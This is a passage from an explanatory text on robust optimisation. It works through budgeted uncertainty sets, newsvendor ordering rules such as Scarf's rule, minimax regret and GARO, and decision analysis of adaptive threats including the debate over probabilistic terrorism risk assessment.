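| 200 (full protection) | 0 | 5,283 | 5.50% |

Almost all the useful protection comes from giving up the first 1.54% of the value. Moving from Γ = 36.8 to full protection gives up another 4% and removes a risk of at most 0.57%. As with the lorry, the price of robustness overstates the loss, because the unprotected plan is overloaded about half the time. A planner who knows that the errors are spread evenly over their ranges can limit the risk to the same 0.57% with a margin of only about 45 units, compared with about 104 in the Γ = 36.8 plan. That planner would lose roughly 0.7% of the value, so about half of the 1.54% loss comes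 from not knowing the distribution.

The portfolio experiment covers 150 stocks whose expected returns rise from 15% for stock 1 to 20% for stock 150. Their ranges also widen, from 2.4 percentage points either side of the expected return for stock 1 to 29 for stock 150. The planner chooses the portfolio whose return is highest after subtracting the Γ largest possible shortfalls. Bertsimas and Sim simulated each portfolio 10,000 times, setting each stock's return independently to the top or bottom of its range.

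| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Highest simulated return | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0% | −8.9% | 48.9% | 28.9 points |
| 10 | 17.8% | 10.8% | 26.2% | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 16.8% | 12.5% | 22.3% | 1.3 points |
| 40 | 16.8% | 12.5% | 22.3% | 1.3 points |
| 45 | 15.0% | 12.7% | 17.4% | 2.4 points |

With no protection, the planner buys only stock 150. As Γ rises, the portfolio spreads out, and when Γ is between about 17 and 41 it holds all 150 stocks, with less money in the riskier ones. Above that range, the planner suddenly switches to stock 1 alone, which is also Soyster's solution. The switch lowers the expected return by 1.8 points and nearly doubles the standard deviation.

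The switch happens because the worst case removes the benefit of diversifying. In the spread-out portfolio, each stock can reduce the return by about 0.1 percentage points, so each extra unit of Γ lowers the guaranteed return by that much. When Γ reaches about 40, the guaranteed return has fallen from 16.8% to about 12.7%, the same as for stock 1 alone. Beyond that, a planner who assumes that stocks fall together gets a higher guarantee by holding only stock 1.

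For PILOT4, Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of 2%, and the budget hardly helped. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Accepting a 2.28% risk of violating a constraint reduced that loss only to 6.90%, and accepting a 15.9% risk reduced it to 6.51%. They attribute this to the small number of uncertain entries, at most 29 in any constraint and only one in some. The size of the entries probably matters too. Protecting against a single bad coefficient in each constraint already worsens the objective by 3.68%, more than half the loss from full protection. When one term is far larger than the others, as in the PILOT4 constraint with a term of −53,700, a budget of 1 protects against most of the possible error.

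### Choosing the budget for an electricity buyer

In California, local governments can form agencies that buy electricity for residents. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar, 2026) plans one such agency's purchases and investments from 2025 to 2040. The prices at which the agency buys and sells power on the wholesale market are uncertain. In the model, import prices can rise and export prices can fall, and Γ limits how many prices can do so at once.

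The nominal plan builds a lot of solar power partly because it assumes the surplus can be sold. As Γ rises, the plan builds less solar and exports less, while meeting the agency's clean-energy and emissions requirements. Jaradat and colleagues calculate a price of robustness of about 14% when Γ covers 28% of the uncertain prices and about 15% at the highest budgets. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes before Γ covers 28% of the prices, so a planner who wants to save money has to choose a budget well below that.

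Their measure compares the protected plan's cost, including the worst price movements that Γ allows, with the nominal plan's cost at nominal prices. It therefore differs from the price of robustness defined earlier, because some of the 14% covers bad prices that may never occur. To see how much the investments themselves cost, they also fixed the capacity chosen at one budget and evaluated it at others. The capacity chosen at Γ = 8% cost little more at nominal prices than the unprotected plan and was somewhat less sensitive to bad prices. That makes a budget of around 8% look attractive, although the result comes from one agency and one set of price forecasts.

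The square-root rule would suggest a far smaller budget. For 10,000 hourly prices, a 1% risk requires Γ of about 234, or 2.3% of the prices. But the hourly errors in a forecast made in 2025 for 2035 are unlikely to be independent. If the region builds more solar power than the forecasters expected, export prices will be low on most sunny afternoons.

### When errors move together

Errors with a common cause do not cancel, so the probability bounds no longer hold. In the knapsack, the plan for Γ = 36.8 leaves about 104 units spare, enough for the 37 or so heaviest items to be 10% over. The packed items have an expected total weight of about 3,896 units. If every item is 10% heavier than recorded because of a faulty scale, the cargo weighs about 4,286 units, or 7% over the limit. The unprotected plan would be 10% over, so the budget prevents less than a third of the overload, while full protection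 prevents all of it.

A shared error changes the risk of an overload even more than the size of the overload. If all the weights share one error, equally likely to be anywhere between −10% and +10%, the cargo is too heavy whenever that error is above 2.7%, which happens 37% of the time. With independent errors, the probability of an overload was at most 0.57%.

Much weaker correlations can also push the risk above the bound. If each pair of weights has a correlation of only 0.05, the total weight of about 160 packed items has three times the standard deviation it would have with independent errors. If the errors are spread evenly over their ranges, the risk of overloading rises to roughly 2.5%, more than four times the bound. So a planner who relies on Γ = 37 out of 200 has to be confident that the errors are almost completely unrelated.

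If all 150 stocks hit the bottom of their ranges in the same year, the diversified portfolio returns 1.4% and stock 1 returns 12.7%. Putting everything into stock 1 is the right choice for an investor whose main fear is such a crash, though it is a poor one if the stocks move independently.

Bertsimas and Sim offer a remedy for cases where the planner can identify the common causes. They replace the separate error for each coefficient with a few independent sources of error, each of which can move many coefficients at once. Γ limits how many sources can go wrong together, and the same probability bound applies, with n now the number of sources. If there is only one source, such as a single scale, the planner has to protect against it fully. With five sources and a 1% risk, the planner has to protect against all five, so the portfolio manager whose 150 stocks depend on five economic factors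 gains almost nothing from a budget.

This version can still give up less performance than Soyster's method, because a plan can combine items that a source of uncertainty affects in opposite ways. An investor who worries about the oil price can hold shares in both an airline and an oil producer. Soyster's method would assume that both shares fall.

### When an opponent chooses the errors

The probability guarantee assumes that errors are symmetric and independent, so it no longer holds if an opponent can choose them. An opponent who could change every weight in the knapsack would make all the items 10% heavier and overload the Γ = 36.8 plan every time.

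The other guarantee still holds. If the opponent can change at most Γ coefficients and the others stay at their nominal values, the plan holds whichever ones the opponent chooses. Seeing the plan first does not help the opponent, because β already accounts for the most damaging choice against that plan. But Γ is now a limit on what the opponent can do, so the planner has to estimate it from the opponent's access, money and time. The square-root rule cannot be used for this estimate, because it depends on errors cancelling.

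The margin must cover ordinary variation in crate weights as well as sabotage. Suppose a saboteur can reach 20 crates and fills each one to 110 kg. The haulier's 98-crate load has exactly enough margin for that, but the other 78 crates still vary by chance, and any net excess among them overloads the lorry. This happens about half the time. To keep the risk below 1%, the haulier needs 200 kg of margin for the saboteur and about 120 kg for chance, which means loading 96 crates. That is still six more than with full protection, but it depends on the estimate of 20 reachable crates being right. If the saboteur can reach 50 crates, the 96-crate load is 100 kg over the limit even without chance variation.

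### Building the set from past data

Planners usually start with records, such as the travel times on each road over the past 50 storms, rather than with known ranges and a known Γ. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) write in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that a principled way to turn such records into a budget set is "largely unknown", more than 20 years after such sets appeared. Their method chooses the lower values, the possible increases and Γ together, so that the budget set matches the records as closely as possible.

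Two factors measure how well the budget set matches the recorded costs. The first, α, is how much the recorded costs must be scaled up to cover everything in the budget set. The second, β (unrelated to the protection term), is how much the budget set must be scaled up to cover every record. The worst recorded cost of a plan that is best for the budget set is then at most αβ times the lowest worst cost any plan could achieve. In one illustration, α is 1.18 and β is 1.32, so the plan's worst cost is at most 1.56 times the best possible. This bound holds for any problem with non-negative decisions, even if errors are not independent. If the records contain storms that delayed every road at once, the method has to take them into account.

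Calculating β is easy, but calculating α is NP-hard in general, though manageable when Γ or the number of records is small. Fairbrother and colleagues also tested approximate methods, which quickly found sets with near-optimal guarantees. The guarantee covers only the recorded cases, so it does not protect a planner with records of 50 storms against a worse one, or against an opponent, who has no reason to act as before.

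### Why a budgeted plan can still be too cautious

Even a small Γ can make a plan guard against cases the planner has good reason to rule out. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) describes a dispatcher who must send an ambulance across a city during a flash flood. The dispatcher doesn't know which roads are flooded, so the model lets any Γ roads have their longest delays. The robust route has the shortest worst-case travel time.

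Sturt proves that, under certain conditions, the normal shortest route is completely clear in the robust route's worst cases. This happens, for example, when the two routes share no roads and the robust route has at least Γ roads. All the delays then fall on the robust route, and a driver who knew where the water was could take the normal route without delay. A dispatcher who has worked through many storms may be fairly sure that a flood this size slows every route. If the dispatcher is right, these worst cases will not happen.

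Sturt's method removes from the uncertainty set every case whose best possible travel time is below a threshold, then recalculates the worst travel time. Because the dispatcher's belief may be vague or wrong, the method gives the result for every threshold, including one so low that it removes nothing.

He tested this on 20 random road networks, each with 60 junctions and 295 roads. Γ was 3, and the longest possible delay on each road was a random multiple, up to eight, of its normal travel time. In 19 of the 20 networks, the robust route's guaranteed time was longer than the worst time faced by a dispatcher who could see the delays before choosing. On average it was 1.389 times as long. Unlike the cold-store owner, the dispatcher is worse off moving first, because an ambulance has to take one route.

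Only six of the 20 networks met at least one of Sturt's conditions under which any threshold above the normal travel time improves the guarantee. In the other networks with a gap, the dispatcher needs a stronger belief about how widespread the flooding is. The belief also has to be about floods, not about someone blocking roads to stop the ambulance. That person would block the dispatcher's route and leave the normal one clear, which is the case the method removes.

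## Choosing a rule less conservative than the worst case

A planner can lose less in a benign environment without shrinking the uncertainty set. The planner could guard against the worst probability distribution instead of the worst outcome, minimize worst-case regret instead of worst-case cost, postpone part of the decision, or settle for meeting a target. These rules need different information and fail in different ways.

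In the newsvendor problem, a seller has to order a product before knowing the demand for it. Suppose each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold units are worthless, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. An order of q units makes a profit of 10 × min(q, D) − 2q when demand is D.

If demand follows a normal distribution, an extra unit is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is above 20%, because it costs 2 and brings in 10. The best order is therefore about 125 units, which earns about 716 on average. Under the nominal plan, the order equals the expected demand of 100 and earns about 680.

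A worst-case seller might guard against any demand from 10 to 190, which is three standard deviations either side of the mean. For any order q of 10 or more, the worst demand is 10, which gives a profit of 100 − 2q, so the seller orders 10 units and earns 80. The premium is 636, or 89% of what the best order would earn.

### Ellipsoidal sets

An uncertainty set for one number is a range. Ellipsoidal sets become useful when several numbers are uncertain. Suppose the seller supplies four towns from one warehouse, and the towns' demands are independent, each with the same mean and standard deviation as before. If every town's demand can fall to 10 on the same day, a seller who plans for the worst case orders 40 units and earns 320.

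An ellipsoidal set limits the combined size of the errors. The planner measures each error in standard deviations, squares it, and requires the squares to sum to at most r². With r = 3, demand in one town can still fall to 10 if the other three stay at their average. If demand falls equally in all four, each can fall by only 1.5 standard deviations, or 45 units, which gives the lowest possible total of 220. The seller therefore orders 220 and earns 1,760, still far below the 3,032 that the best order for normal demand would earn on average.

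For any plan whose cost is linear in the uncertain quantities, the worst cost over the ellipsoid is the average cost plus r times the standard deviation of the cost. The planner therefore needs to know how the errors vary together. If wet weather cuts sales equally in all four towns, the standard deviation of the total is 120 instead of 60. An ellipsoid that accounts for this again allows the total to fall to 40.

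The size of the set is also hard to choose. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, tested ellipsoids on a problem with 50 uncertain costs, using simulated records. The best combinations of average and worst results came from ellipsoids with at most 12% of the squared radius of the one that contained 99% of the records. None of the records lay inside these smaller ellipsoids, so Kurtz and van Parys call the guarantees from them practically useless.

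This is too harsh if the planner trusts the normal distribution that generated those records. The 12% ellipsoid adds a margin of about three standard deviations to the plan's expected cost, so the cost should exceed the guaranteed figure less than 0.2% of the time. With 50 independent errors, nearly every outcome lies far from the centre, but few lie far out in the one direction that raises the plan's cost. A planner who doesn't trust the distribution can't rely on the 0.2% figure.

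### Scarf's rule

In 1958 Herbert Scarf assumed that the seller knows the mean and standard deviation of demand but not the shape of its distribution. The seller chooses the order with the highest average profit under the worst distribution that fits those two numbers. This plan is distributionally robust because it assumes the worst distribution, with demand then drawn at random from it.

To derive the order, let μ be the mean and σ the standard deviation. The shortage, which is the part of demand above q, equals half of |D − q| + (D − q). The average of |D − q| is at most the square root of the average of (D − q)², which is √(σ² + (q − μ)²). The average shortage is therefore at most

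½ [√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ)]

which is the bound that *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) attributes to Scarf. The seller's average profit is 10μ − 2q minus 10 times the average shortage. Writing x for q − 100, the lowest possible average profit is

800 + 3x − 5√(900 + x²)

This is highest when x/√(900 + x²) = 0.6, which gives x = 22.5. The seller orders 122.5 units and is sure of an average profit of at least 680. For other prices, with η = 1 − cost/price, the rule is

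q = μ + (σ/2) × (2η − 1)/√(η(1 − η))

The worst distribution for this order has a demand of 85 on 80% of days and 160 on the other 20%, which gives the required mean of 100 and standard deviation of 30. The opponent can't keep demand at 10, or even at 85, because high days have to offset the low ones.

Under normal demand, Scarf's order earns about 715.65 on average, 0.36 less than the best order. That premium was 636 for the seller who planned for the worst demand that could occur each day. Scarf's rule also plans for the worst case, but only among demand distributions with the given mean and standard deviation. The cost of worst-case planning therefore depends on which cases the planner allows for.

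Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) reply to critics who object that no real product has only two possible levels of demand. In *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, they argue that the order matters in practice, not the distribution behind it. They show that Scarf's order is also the best one for a continuous distribution with infinite variance, a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom whose lower part is moved to zero. A seller who follows Scarf therefore orders as though extreme demand were fairly common.

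This makes little difference at moderate margins and much more at high ones. If the price were 200 instead of 10, Scarf's order would be 248 and the best order for normal demand 170. The extra units would cost about 0.7% of expected profit. Das and colleagues found that such large orders do better than the standard ones when even a small share of demand comes from a heavy-tailed distribution.

Scarf's rule does worse when demand is skewed and margins are thin. Suppose the price is 5 and demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 100, so small values are the most common. Scarf's order is 120 and the best order is 92, so following the rule lowers expected profit by about 6.5%. When demand varies a lot, the order under Scarf's rule can also be zero. At a price of 10 this happens once the standard deviation exceeds 200, because the opponent can then choose a demand of zero on more than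 80% of days. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) finds a similar cut-off for sellers who dislike risk.

According to *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023), the rule still works if the seller knows only a range for the mean and an upper limit on the variance. In this example, the worst combination is the lowest mean with the largest standard deviation. If the seller knows only that the mean is between 90 and 110 and that the standard deviation is at most 40, the seller orders 90 + 30 = 120 units. Under the normal demand assumed here, that order earns about 714.7.

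### Wasserstein sets

A seller with past records can instead build a set of distributions around the recorded one. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. In a type-1 Wasserstein set, the opponent can choose any distribution within a distance ε of the recorded one, so ε is the largest average change in demand the opponent can make.

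For this seller, a type-1 set provides no protection until it is very large. When demand is below the order, each further unit of lost demand costs the seller 10, whatever the order was. The opponent therefore reduces the average profit by 10ε for every order near the best one, so the best order stays at 125. If the opponent can move demand by more than about 72 units on average, the best order drops straight to zero. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, report much the same pattern for a similar inventory problem and conclude that this set may be a poor choice for it.

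A type-∞ set limits how far the opponent can move demand on each day, rather than on average. If the limit is 10 units, the opponent cuts demand by 10 every day, and the seller orders 115 instead of 125. Under normal demand this order earns about 711, so the premium is about 5. The planner needs a reliable estimate of the demand distribution and a limit on how wrong it can be.

Gotoh and colleagues also show that protecting against one set of distributions can increase the danger from another. Their seller has the same cost and price as the seller above but pays a penalty of 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand is usually small and occasionally very large. They simulated 100 demands, calculated the best order for that sample, 24 units, and used it as the nominal plan. They then computed robust orders for two sets of distributions.

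The first was a chi-squared set, which limits the squared relative changes in the probabilities, and it gave an order of 44 units. The second set limited how much the probability of any outcome could rise, to 1.45 times its estimated value, and gave an order of 18 units. Gotoh and colleagues call this set "budgeted", although it doesn't limit how many quantities go wrong, as Γ does. Depending on the set, a seller responds to uncertainty by nearly doubling the order or by cutting it by a quarter.

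They explain the difference by comparing how fast the worst average cost rises as each set begins to grow. For the chi-squared set, the rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the cost. A larger order reduces this rate because the biggest losses come from very high demand that the seller cannot meet. For the second set, the rate is the gap between the average cost and the lowest possible cost. Cutting the order reduces this gap by limiting how much the seller can earn on a good day, but it makes shortages worse. Under the chi-squared set, the order of 18 is less robust than the nominal 24.

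Gotoh and colleagues advise planners to look first at the spread of results under the nominal plan and pick an uncertainty set that targets the part of that spread that worries them. Even the right set can be expensive. In their example, moving from 24 units to 44 lowered the standard deviation of the cost from 211 to 186 but cut the average profit from 13.2 to 3.3.

### Minimax regret

A seller who knows only the range of possible demand, 10 to 190, can minimise the largest regret instead of the largest loss. If demand is below the order, each unsold unit wastes 2, so regret is at most 2(q − 10). If demand is above the order, each missed sale wastes 8, so regret is at most 8(190 − q). The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

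2(q − 10) = 8(190 − q)

This gives an order of 154 units and a largest regret of 288. Under normal demand, the order earns about 688, so the premium is 28.

The table compares the orders so far, and its last column shows the profit if demand turns out to be 10.

| Rule | What the imagined opponent may choose | Order | Average profit under normal demand | Profit if demand is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
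| Worst case | Any demand from 10 to 190 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Nominal plan | Nothing, since demand is taken to be 100 | 100 | 680 | −100 |
| Minimax regret | Any demand from 10 to 190, to maximise regret | 154 | 688 | −208 |
| Scarf's rule | Any distribution with the right mean and standard deviation | 122.5 | 715.65 | −145 |
| Best order for normal demand | Nothing, since the distribution is known | 125.2 | 716.01 | −150 |

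If a real opponent could set demand at 10, the exposure would be 225 for Scarf's order and 288 for the regret order. Scarf's seller has a tiny premium only because the rule is based on the assumption that no such opponent exists.

The regret order depends only on the ends of the demand range. If the seller thinks demand could reach 300, the order rises to 242 and the average profit under normal demand falls to about 516. The worst-case order stays at 10, because a higher maximum demand can't reduce the profit of a seller who orders so little. A planner who uses minimax regret therefore has to estimate the best possible outcome as carefully as the worst.

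More information about demand narrows the gap between the rules. Perakis and Roels (2008), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information*, derive regret-minimising orders for sellers who know facts such as the mean, the variance or the symmetry of demand. Zhu, Zhang and Ye (2006), in *Newsvendor Optimization with Limited Distribution Information*, give an example in which demand has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 122. Scarf's rule gives an order of 915 units with a largest regret of 486, and minimax regret gives an order of 912 units with a largest regret of 463.

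Zhu and colleagues prefer to minimise the ratio of the seller's cost to the lowest possible cost, since a regret of $100 is serious if the lowest cost is $200 and minor if it is $2,000. Under their rule, the seller orders 910 units and pays, on average, at most 30% more than a seller who knew the distribution.

Chen and Xie (2020), in *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Demand and Yield Randomness*, recommend regret as a criterion that avoids both the pessimism of maximin and the optimism of assuming the best case. In the journal version (2021), they apply it to a type-∞ Wasserstein set around past data.

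Kurtz and van Parys argue that regret can be too optimistic. In the seller's case, suppose the nominal plan orders 100 units. If demand turns out to be any amount lower, the regret order of 154 earns 108 less than the nominal order, because the seller can't sell the 54 extra units. The regret plan therefore protects the seller from low demand less than a plan that ignores uncertainty.

Their own example is a hub serving customers at uncertain locations, where each customer's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance. The regret-minimising location had higher worst-case dissatisfaction than the nominal location for every size of prediction error. Regret here is the squared distance between the hub and the customers' true average position, so the regret rule ignores distant customers' unavoidable dissatisfaction, which the worst-case rule counts.

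Whether this is a fault depends on the planner's aims. If missed sales matter as much as wasted stock, the regret seller was right to prepare for high demand, and under normal demand the regret plan earns slightly more than the nominal plan. If the planner fears someone who wants profits to be low, missed sales on good days are irrelevant. Regret is also hard to compute for larger problems. Finding the plan with the smallest maximum regret over a range of data is NP-hard even for linear problems. Kurtz and van Parys had to approximate it in their tests by using only the recorded cases.

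### Deciding part of the plan later

All of these sellers order only once, before seeing the demand. Suppose the seller can also buy more units at 4 each after seeing it. The worst-case seller still orders 10 units at first and is still sure of only 80, because demand might be 10. But on average this seller buys 90 more units and earns 6 on each, so the average profit rises from 80 to 620.

With the late option, the best order for normal demand is 100 units, which earns about 752. The premium falls from 636 to 132, even though the rule and the range are the same. A seller who minimises regret does even better. Ordering a unit too many or too few wastes 2 either way, so this seller orders the midpoint of the range, 100, which is the best order.

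A seller who can buy more later has an adjustable plan, like those Bertsimas and Goyal compared with fixed plans. In larger problems, the later decision could depend on the outcome in any way, which makes the best plan hard to compute, so planners often consider only linear rules. The worst-case seller's rule, to buy D − 10 more units, is already linear.

The planner has to know what information will arrive and when, and what late decisions will cost. The plan fails if the late option disappears when it is needed. If demand surges everywhere at once, the supplier may run out or raise the price, and at any price above 10 the option is worthless.

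Gotoh and colleagues study a different late option, the right to return unsold units to the supplier. For an order of 44 units, this option reduced the standard deviation of the cost from 186 to 178 and left the average profit unchanged at 3.3. They charge the seller only the option's expected payoff and acknowledge that a real supplier would probably charge more.

### Robust satisficing

Some planners find it easier to name an acceptable result than to say how wrong their forecasts might be. Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou proposed robust satisficing, in which the planner sets a target that the plan must meet if the prediction is correct, then chooses the plan whose result falls below the target most slowly as the prediction becomes less accurate. In RSOME's knapsack example, the cargo must be worth at least a target amount, and the planner minimises k, the largest overload per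 unit of total error in the weights.

Suppose the seller predicts a demand of 100, accepts that it could be anything from 10 to 190, and wants a profit of 720. To reach that target if the prediction is correct, the seller must order at least 720/8 = 90 units. Ordering more would only make the profit fall faster when demand is low, so the seller orders 90. The profit then falls short of 720 by at most about 8.9 for each unit of error in the prediction. If demand is normally distributed, the seller earns about 644 on average, so the premium is 72.

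A worst-case seller who believes that demand will be between 90 and 110 would also order 90 units. More generally, Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the shape of the problem, some satisficing plan is always a worst-case plan for a set of a certain size. The planner has to choose a target instead of the size of the set, and the target can be just as arbitrary. If the possible errors have no limit, there may be no plan that meets the satisficing condition.

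### Regret against a planner who knows the size of the error

Kurtz and van Parys propose a rule for planners whose predictions are usually good but come without a reliable error bound, as machine-learning predictions often do. They compare each plan with an oracle, an imaginary planner who knows how large the prediction error could be but still plans for the worst within that limit. The extra worst-case cost of plan x at error size γ is its adversarial regret:

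A(x, γ) = (worst cost of x within γ) − (lowest worst cost of any plan within γ)

Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization (GARO) finds the plan that keeps this gap small for every γ at once. Its simplest form minimises the largest gap. Planners can also let the permitted gap grow with the size of the error.

When the seller's predicted demand is 100, an oracle that knows demand is within γ of the prediction orders 100 − γ and earns 8(100 − γ). An order of q units, between 10 and 100, falls furthest behind the oracle at one of two extremes. The gap is 8(100 − q) if the prediction is exact and 2(q − 10) if demand can fall to 10. The larger of these gaps is smallest at q = 82, where both are 144. The largest gap is 180 for the nominal order, 288 for the regret order and 720 for the worst-case order.

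Yet the order of 82 earns only about 605 under normal demand, less than the nominal plan. The oracle also plans for the worst case, so the comparison leaves out the sales a seller misses when demand is high. GARO therefore doesn't always reduce the premium, and the result again depends on what the opponent is allowed to choose.

The method works much better if the opponent chooses among distributions. Suppose the seller knows that mean demand is 100 and that its standard deviation is at most 60. The oracle knows the limit σ on the standard deviation and follows Scarf's rule, which guarantees an average profit of 800 − 4σ. The GARO order is 113.5, and its guarantee is never more than 27 below the oracle's. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 30, the GARO order earns about 709 on average, while a seller who applied Scarf's rule with a standard deviation of 60 would order 145 and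 earn about 701.

In Kurtz and van Parys's simulations with 50 uncertain costs, GARO generally gave better combinations of average and worst results than the other rules when the costs were normally distributed. It took about six seconds per problem, compared with about one second for the others. With heavy-tailed costs, the versions of GARO that let the gap grow fastest matched the nominal plan's average but had larger worst-case costs than most of the other rules. GARO also doesn't guarantee a small gap. If no plan comes close to the oracle at every error size, the smallest achievable gap will be large, but the planner will know that before committing to a plan.

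## Judging whether a threat responds to the defence

The newsvendor rules differ in what they let an imagined opponent choose. A planner also needs to know whether the real threat behaves like an opponent, and can ask four questions to help judge this.

1. Does the threat observe the defence, or guess at it?
2. Does whoever is behind it gain from the harm?
3. Can it shift to another target, time or method?
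4. Does its probability change when the planner adds protection?

The environment is benign if protection doesn't change the threat's probability. But a planner usually has to judge this before building anything, when no data exist on how protection affects that probability. The answers about observation, gain and shifting help the planner predict the effect.

| Threat | Observes the defence | Gains from the harm | Can shift | Probability changes with protection |
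| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake | No | No | No | No |
| Storms in a drifting climate | No | No | No | No, but it changes over time |
| Pathogen evolving resistance | No | No, it spreads whether or not it harms | Yes, by mutation and selection | Yes |
| Burglar | Yes | Only from the goods | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorist group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reinforcing a building reduces the damage an earthquake does but doesn't change the probability that one occurs. A planner who confuses the probability of an event with the damage it does will treat every hazard that protection can reduce as if an opponent were behind it.

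Drift, a change in the threat that the defence didn't cause, is easy to mistake for a response. Suppose a town builds a sea wall against a flood that used to come once in 100 years, and over the following decades the same flood starts to come once in 50. Storms also got worse on coasts without walls, and would have got worse here without one. The town needs to update its estimate of the odds, but it can still treat the storms as random.

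### Threats that respond without intent

When a doctor treats an infection with an antibiotic, any bacteria that happen to resist it survive and multiply. Wider use of the drug therefore makes resistant infections more common. A pathogen falls between a benign environment and an adversary, because selection favours whatever spreads under the current treatment, regardless of how much it harms patients or whether it would survive the next treatment.

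This limits what the planner has to guard against. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A, and the same proportion independently resists drug B. An infection of a billion bacteria contains about ten that survive drug A alone, which may be enough for it to regrow. The chance that it contains a bacterium resistant to both drugs is about one in 10 million, so giving the drugs together should work. A worst-case planner would reject the combination, because an opponent who could choose the strain would pick the doubly resistant one. The calculation fails if a single mutation protects against both drugs.

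Some human attacks have a similar structure. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) models a person defending a cloud system against a bot that learns which actions work but has no model of the defender, a policy the paper calls "adaptive, but not hierarchically strategic". A defender facing such a bot must expect it to move towards weak points but needn't worry about feints. But the defender's greater sophistication is an assumption of the model, and people can write bots that feint.

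A burglar notices defences and changes his target, but he wants the jewellery and gains nothing from the householder's distress. Suppose one house contains $5,000 of goods, its neighbour contains $3,000, and a burglar has an 80% chance of getting away with the goods from either. He expects to take $4,000 from the first house and $2,400 from the second, so he chooses the first. If an alarm there halves his chance, he expects only $2,000 and goes next door. The alarm has removed the first householder's risk, but the street still loses $2,400 on average. Whether the alarm works therefore depends on whose losses the planner counts.

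A facility can face several kinds of threat, so the planner should ask the questions about each one separately. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) models a physical threat as unintentional and a cyber threat as an attacker's decision, both within a single model. The cold-store owner could likewise treat storm outages as chance while asking whether a former employee has a grudge.

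### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorist groups count as responsive on all four questions, but risk analysts have disagreed about what follows from this. Probabilistic risk assessment, which began in the study of nuclear reactor accidents, estimates how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. For terrorism, analysts often multiply the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, arguing that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst currently knows, so judging the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from judging that of a natural or engineering failure.

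Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that attackers act on their own information, which may differ from the analyst's. In their main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. With no defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000.

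An analyst who uses only the shared information predicts that the attacker will choose B, and so protects heavily against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 60% chance that he learns it would and attacks with B. Otherwise he switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while light protection against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

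The table gives the expected deaths, in thousands, for each defence. In the last column, the attacker can test both plans and chooses A if both would work.

| Defence | Attacker can test neither plan | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy against A | 600 | 612 | 450 |
| Heavy against B | 60 | 180 | 342 |
| Light against both | 120 | 144 | 144 |

The example shows that a 100% probability for plan B can be a bad estimate, but it doesn't show that probabilities are the wrong tool. The attacker here doesn't respond to the defence, because he looks only at the chance of success and the defence reduces deaths without changing that chance. An analyst who gave B a probability of 60% and A 40% would find the best plan by ordinary expected value. If the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can test B, but is sure he can't test A, light protection against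 both is better once the chance of a test exceeds 62.5%.

Brown and Cox accept that analysts could model what the attacker may learn. When the defender doesn't know this, they recommend the minimax choice over the possible attack probabilities. Here that is light protection against both plans, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker can't test either plan, this choice leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than heavy protection against B.

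The defender's risk rises when the attacker can test both plans, contrary to the claim that it is lowest then. The attacker sometimes finds that neither plan would work and gives up, which lowers the probability of an attempt from 100% to 72%. But every attempt now succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

A different example is a stronger objection to Ezell's position. Suppose analysts publish a ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail, so he chooses the third. Any ranking is then wrong as soon as he reads it, and better experts would not help. Earthquakes do not pose this problem because a ranking does not affect their likelihood. The analysts could keep the ranking secret, but visible defences may reveal much the same information.

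Ezell and colleagues are right that a probability can be conditional on anything the analyst knows. But if the threat responds to the defence, the probability of attack has to be conditional on the defence. To compare two defences, the planner therefore needs a probability for each combination of attack and defence. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can estimate these probabilities.

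### Putting probabilities on the opponent's reasoning

Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, gave an early method that allows for attackers who shift to other kinds of attack in response to countermeasures. They made the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value to the attackers, as the defender judges it. In their illustration, which uses fictitious numbers, four kinds of attack are worth 0.27, 5.6, 8.3 and 12.2 to one group, so the group chooses the last about 47% of the time. If a countermeasure reduced that attack's value to 4, its probability would fall to 22%, and the probability of the next most attractive attack would rise from 31% to 46%.

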